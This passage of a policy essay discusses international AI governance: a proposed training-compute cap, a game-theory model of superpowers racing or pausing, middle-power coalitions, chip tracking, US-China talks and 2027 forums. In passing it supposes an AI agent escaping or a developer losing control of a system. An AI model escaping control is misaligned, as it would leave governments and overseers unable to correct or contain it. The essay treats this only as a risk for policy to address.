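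The United States and China would be the first members of the governing council. Others could join later, especially states with "specific leverage over AI development", which could well include the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. This differs greatly from Brazil's idea of a body where every state has an equal say.

The training limit would cause more immediate trouble. It is a hundredth of the 10^26 threshold in Korean law, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times as much compute as the limit allows. Noetra, a Japanese project to build models for robots and factories, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which could probably reach the limit in less than a day. The limit would apply equally to American and Chinese companies, but people could still use existing models, so the countries that already have the best ones would keep much of their lead.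 Governments that want sovereign AI would presumably object.

Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not yet exist. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that an agreement between only the United States and China might last a couple of years before someone else did. If that is right, the superpowers would eventually need other countries' cooperation, which gives middle powers some bargaining power before they have a frontier model.

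### When would a superpower stop?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to show that the usual argument against any such agreement, that each superpower does better by racing whatever its rival does, holds only under certain conditions.

The model has two players, both superpowers. Each chooses once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause for maximum safety. A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1. If the winner stays in control of its system, the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing at W = 1 and as much as the winner at W = 0. If the winner loses control of its system, both states lose C.

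A pausing winner never loses control in this model. A racing winner keeps control with probability s = 0.85, so there is a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. In return, racing raises a state's chance of beating a rival that has paused. With s₁ for a state's own safety level and s₂ for its rival's, the expected payoff is:

P(win) × [s₁ − (1 − s₁)C] + P(lose) × [s₂(1 − W) − (1 − s₂)C]

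If the rival has paused, a state does at least as well by pausing too when:

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1

Here L is the state's chance of losing if both make the same choice. B measures how much speed a racer gains, and equals (1 − s)/σ, where σ stands for uncertainty about the technology. When σ is small, even a slight advantage tends to decide the race. If the rival is racing, the bar for pausing alone is higher:

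C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × L − 1

Suppose the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and σ = 0.1. The formulas then give thresholds of about 1.6 for joining a pause and 8.9 for pausing alone. At C = 4, losing control is four times as bad as a safe win is good, and one state's payoffs are:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State pauses** | 0.50 | −0.31 |
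| **State races** | 0.20 | −0.18 |

A state that breaks a joint pause raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%, but its payoff falls from 0.50 to 0.20 because it now runs a 12% risk of a catastrophe worth −4. So neither state wants to be the first to break the pause. But if the rival is already racing, a state does better to keep racing too, because stopping alone reduces the risk of catastrophe only from 15% to 12% and lowers its chance of winning to 18%. A joint pause and a joint race are therefore both stable, and the outcome depends on whether each state believes that the other will stop. If the loss from a catastrophe is below 1.6 instead of 4, both states race, and if it is above 8.9, each stops regardless of the other. If one state is well ahead, the leader pauses and the other keeps racing over some range of losses.

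The model includes no middle powers, but it suggests where they could have some influence. Test results and incident reports could change how leaders estimate C. Inspectors trusted by both sides could help where the outcome depends on beliefs about the rival. A credible promise to share benefits would lower W, although a middle power cannot make that promise for the winner. At W = 0.7, the threshold for a joint pause falls from 1.6 to about 0.8.

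The result depends heavily on the assumption that researchers would use a pause to solve the control problem. In the model, a joint pause is worth 0.50 to each state because it still ends with one of them safely winning. A government might instead expect a long halt with no solution in sight, which would be worth less. The game is also played only once and treats each country as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more competitors would make pausing rational in fewer cases.

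Their evidence that governments increasingly fear loss of control is also mixed. They cite the Bletchley Declaration and the creation of safety institutes, but governments left loss of control out of the Paris statement in 2025 and the New Delhi declaration in 2026. The autumn calls, which came after their paper, support the claim better, though neither superpower signed them.

### Can middle powers act first?

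Other writers would start without Washington and Beijing. The Bennett School (2026), a public policy school at Cambridge, describes a "third path" between submission and self-sufficiency, in which small groups of countries cooperate on particular problems and bargain together. The countries' rules could differ as long as they provided equivalent security and accountability. The Quincy Institute's *Workarounding while the international order fractures* describes middle powers reducing their dependence and shaping new rules without waiting for the two leading powers or for weakened international bodies.

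These proposals are much easier to begin than the draft treaty, but they serve a different purpose. If twenty countries without a frontier developer agreed to pause, no frontier training run would stop. They could still agree on definitions, test methods and inspection techniques, which would save months if the superpowers ever wanted a deal. Chatham House (2026) gives a reason to do that work early. It considers global coordination "close to impossible" at present, because the United States and China put national advantage first and middle powers are falling further behind, so it wants governments and companies to prepare for an AI-driven crisis, after which agreement may become possible. This is sensible for recoverable crises, but a loss of control might leave nobody in a position to negotiate.

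### Pooling computing power and bargaining for access

Brookings has the most detailed plan for pooling resources, under the name modular sovereignty. Countries would share what needs scale, including major training runs, computing power and testing, and keep control of their own applications. Japan, South Korea and Europe would start the group, perhaps with Noetra, which has 44 investors. Canada, India, Britain, Australia and the Nordic countries could join later. The group could not match China on price, so it would concentrate on hospitals, power grids, ports and other markets where buyers care who controls a system.

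The cost would be several hundred billion dollars over several years, while European and national funds can plausibly provide only tens of billions. Brookings wants governments to make up some of the difference as customers. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, and firm orders would let companies borrow, much as early orders helped the aircraft maker Airbus. This can go wrong, as it did with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that spent years on standards and never had a product for which one party was responsible.

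*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a more ambitious proposal published by the Oxford Martin School, argues that "bridge powers" could jointly build frontier models within a few years, though keeping up would probably take much more investment. It notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates the available talent, because it includes people from those countries who work in the United States and may not want to leave.

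Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) also recommends sovereign AI strategies, which it says cover influencing and deploying the technology as well as building it. It favours alliances that pool resources, and research into smaller models that cost less to train and run. It presents the UAE as an example of aligning with the United States from a position of strength. That strength is limited, because Emirati companies must meet American conditions to keep receiving chips.

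Anton Leicht is much more sceptical of joint projects. In *What AI Summits Are For*, written on the way to New Delhi, he warns that a country that bets on independence could be cut off from both leading powers' AI. He expects the United States and China to govern the technology themselves and to resist outside attempts to set its pace. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Leicht suggests that they secure access by aligning with one power, playing both sides or attempting a very ambitious sovereign project, while keeping a valuable place in the supply chain.

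Leicht is persuasive about what summits can achieve, and his advice would probably make a country richer, but it would do less to protect it from catastrophic risk. If a developer in California lost control of a system, a country with an excellent adoption strategy would be no safer than its neighbours, and might be more exposed if it had put AI into every ministry.

Pooling could even add to the danger, because a new frontier developer in Europe or Japan would be one more competitor with its own chance of an accident. The Brookings plan carries less of this risk because it focuses on industrial uses. Its members would earn access to shared computing power by contributing money, technology or purchases. They could also add a safety condition, such as outside testing of every large training run, though Brookings does not propose one.

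Joint bargaining for access needs far less money. Governments that buy American models could all ask for the same contract terms, including notice before a cut-off, an older model to fall back on, and equal treatment of foreign and American users in an emergency. Washington could still override the contracts, as it showed in June 2026, but doing so would break a promise to many allies at once.

### Using supply chains and markets for restraint

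Europe, Japan and South Korea make much of what American AI depends on, including lithography machines, optics, wafers and high-bandwidth memory. Brookings opposes using these supplies as leverage, because that would invite a confrontation. It expects even a friendly coalition to provoke threats from Washington, such as new licence conditions on advanced chips, tighter rules for cloud customers or use of the American trade law that covers semiconductors.

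Withholding equipment would also be a clumsy way to improve safety, since the same chips run hospital software and dangerous experiments. Tracking new chips is a narrower measure that looks more promising, and Scher and colleagues point out that the concentrated supply chain makes it possible. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could start recording where advanced chips go and who operates them. The American government already wants some of this information to stop smuggling, so it might accept a common register more readily than an embargo. The three countries would first have to agree on the purpose, and no autumn text had all three on its first list, which is not encouraging.

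Researchers disagree about how much a large market can achieve through its AI rules. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that these rules spread less easily than the EU's data-protection rules did, because companies rebuilt their systems to meet the data rules but can sell the same AI model everywhere and prepare fuller documents for Europe. The counter-argument is that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI applies to the model itself, and that building a separate model for each market would be expensive. The second argument seems stronger for severe risks, at least when a rule requires a change to the model before training ends. As a last resort, a company can keep its best model out of the market, and governments that fear losing access would find that threat hard to face alone.

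### Dependence and divided interests

Gideon Rachman doubts the whole project, arguing in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026) that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. This objection applies especially to pooling, because every large cluster middle powers now plan needs chips that Washington can refuse to supply.

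Their interests also differ. GZERO Media's *Stuck in the middle?* (2026) observes that middle powers want to reshape the global order but first have to work out how to act together. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) describes three competing approaches to AI: an American one led by companies and investors, a Chinese one led by the state, and a European one centred on rights. Coalition members would bring parts of all three. Some also gain from not choosing between the United States and China. Kazakhstan benefits from investment by both, though it is in a "very precarious spot", according to Fortune's *Everyone is hedging* (2026). It signed the September call, but a coalition that angered either country would test that commitment. Even the obvious partners have disputes. Brookings mentions that Japan and South Korea mistrust each other over technology transfer, and that European governments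 compete to host the same data centres.

One reply is that the leading AI powers also depend on middle powers, as in the chip supply chain, but this is true of only a few countries and does little for Kenya or Brazil. Another is that members of a coalition need not agree on everything. The former British foreign secretary William Hague (2026) quotes Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, on building coalitions "issues by issue" among partners with enough common ground. Under this approach, India could join work on incident reporting without accepting limits on its own models. The political analyst Ian Bremmer (2026) warns that while middle powers wait, the United States and China will lock developing countries into bilateral deals on infrastructure, digital systems and security.

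These replies are convincing for testing and reporting, where members can contribute unequally and no one has to defy a superpower. They are much weaker for attempts to restrain a developer, because the pressure members can apply is limited by how much retaliation they are willing to accept. Rachman's objection can therefore help middle powers choose which coalitions to start with, but it does not give them much reason to avoid coalitions altogether.

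### The US–China talks

In September 2026 the two leading powers, the United States and China, announced a formal dialogue with each other on AI and a channel for communicating about emergency incidents. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), an event on 23 November, discussed how they were carrying these plans forward. Four days earlier the American, Chinese and Russian presidents had met in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that President Trump said, without giving details, that he and President Xi had agreed "joint guardrails" were needed. Rachman judged that "nothing of significance was agreed" at the summit.

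Even modest talks could matter, because fear of the other side keeps a race going in the middle range of the game-theory model. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They warn that an American attempt to win could provoke the competition it is meant to prevent. The dangers they identify are being overtaken by the rival, starting a war and losing control of AI. Middle powers have no chance of winning the race but would suffer from a war or a loss of control.

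An incident channel between the United States and China would reduce the risk that either mistakes an accident for an attack, but governments such as Indonesia's or Kenya's might still not learn that an AI agent had escaped. The two superpowers might also agree on rules that protect their shared lead in AI. Middle powers have some grounds for asking to join the talks, since any limit on training or on stolen models would need to be enforced in their data centres too.

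### Where governments meet in 2027

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance holds its second session in New York in May 2027. Supporters of the September call could present a plan for their institution there, and Brazil would find it hard to object to the venue. The Dialogue can only hold discussions, so governments would have to decide separately to create the institution.

Switzerland will host the next AI summit, in Geneva. It was not among the initial signatories of any of the three autumn texts, which may help it bring the different groups together. Like previous hosts, it has considerable freedom to decide whether to put severe risks back in the main text. It could also invite governments to adopt the common definition of an incident that the Paris signatories began to discuss in November. Adopting it would be a small promise, but unlike with most summit promises, outsiders could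 check whether governments had kept it.

The G20 under Britain's presidency offers the best mix of members. *Towards Reconstitution of the G20* (Snower, 2026) notes that the UK government has confirmed it will host in 2027. Nine of the twelve countries in the endorsement table are members, including India, Brazil, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, as are the United States and China. Snower also notes that G20 leaders began meeting in response to the 2008 financial crisis, so the group has some history of acting quickly when governments are frightened.

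Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) calls for Britain to help middle powers cooperate. In *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), Krasodomski sees Britain's G20 presidency as a chance to secure global guardrails against loss of control, but thinks Britain needs the support of the United States and China. That probably rules out a new institution or a cap on training for now, because G20 leaders decide by consensus. Britain could instead ask the United States and China to extend alerts from their incident channel to the other G20 members. Neither country would have to stop building anything, and India and Brazil would hear about a serious accident from the governments responsible for oversight.
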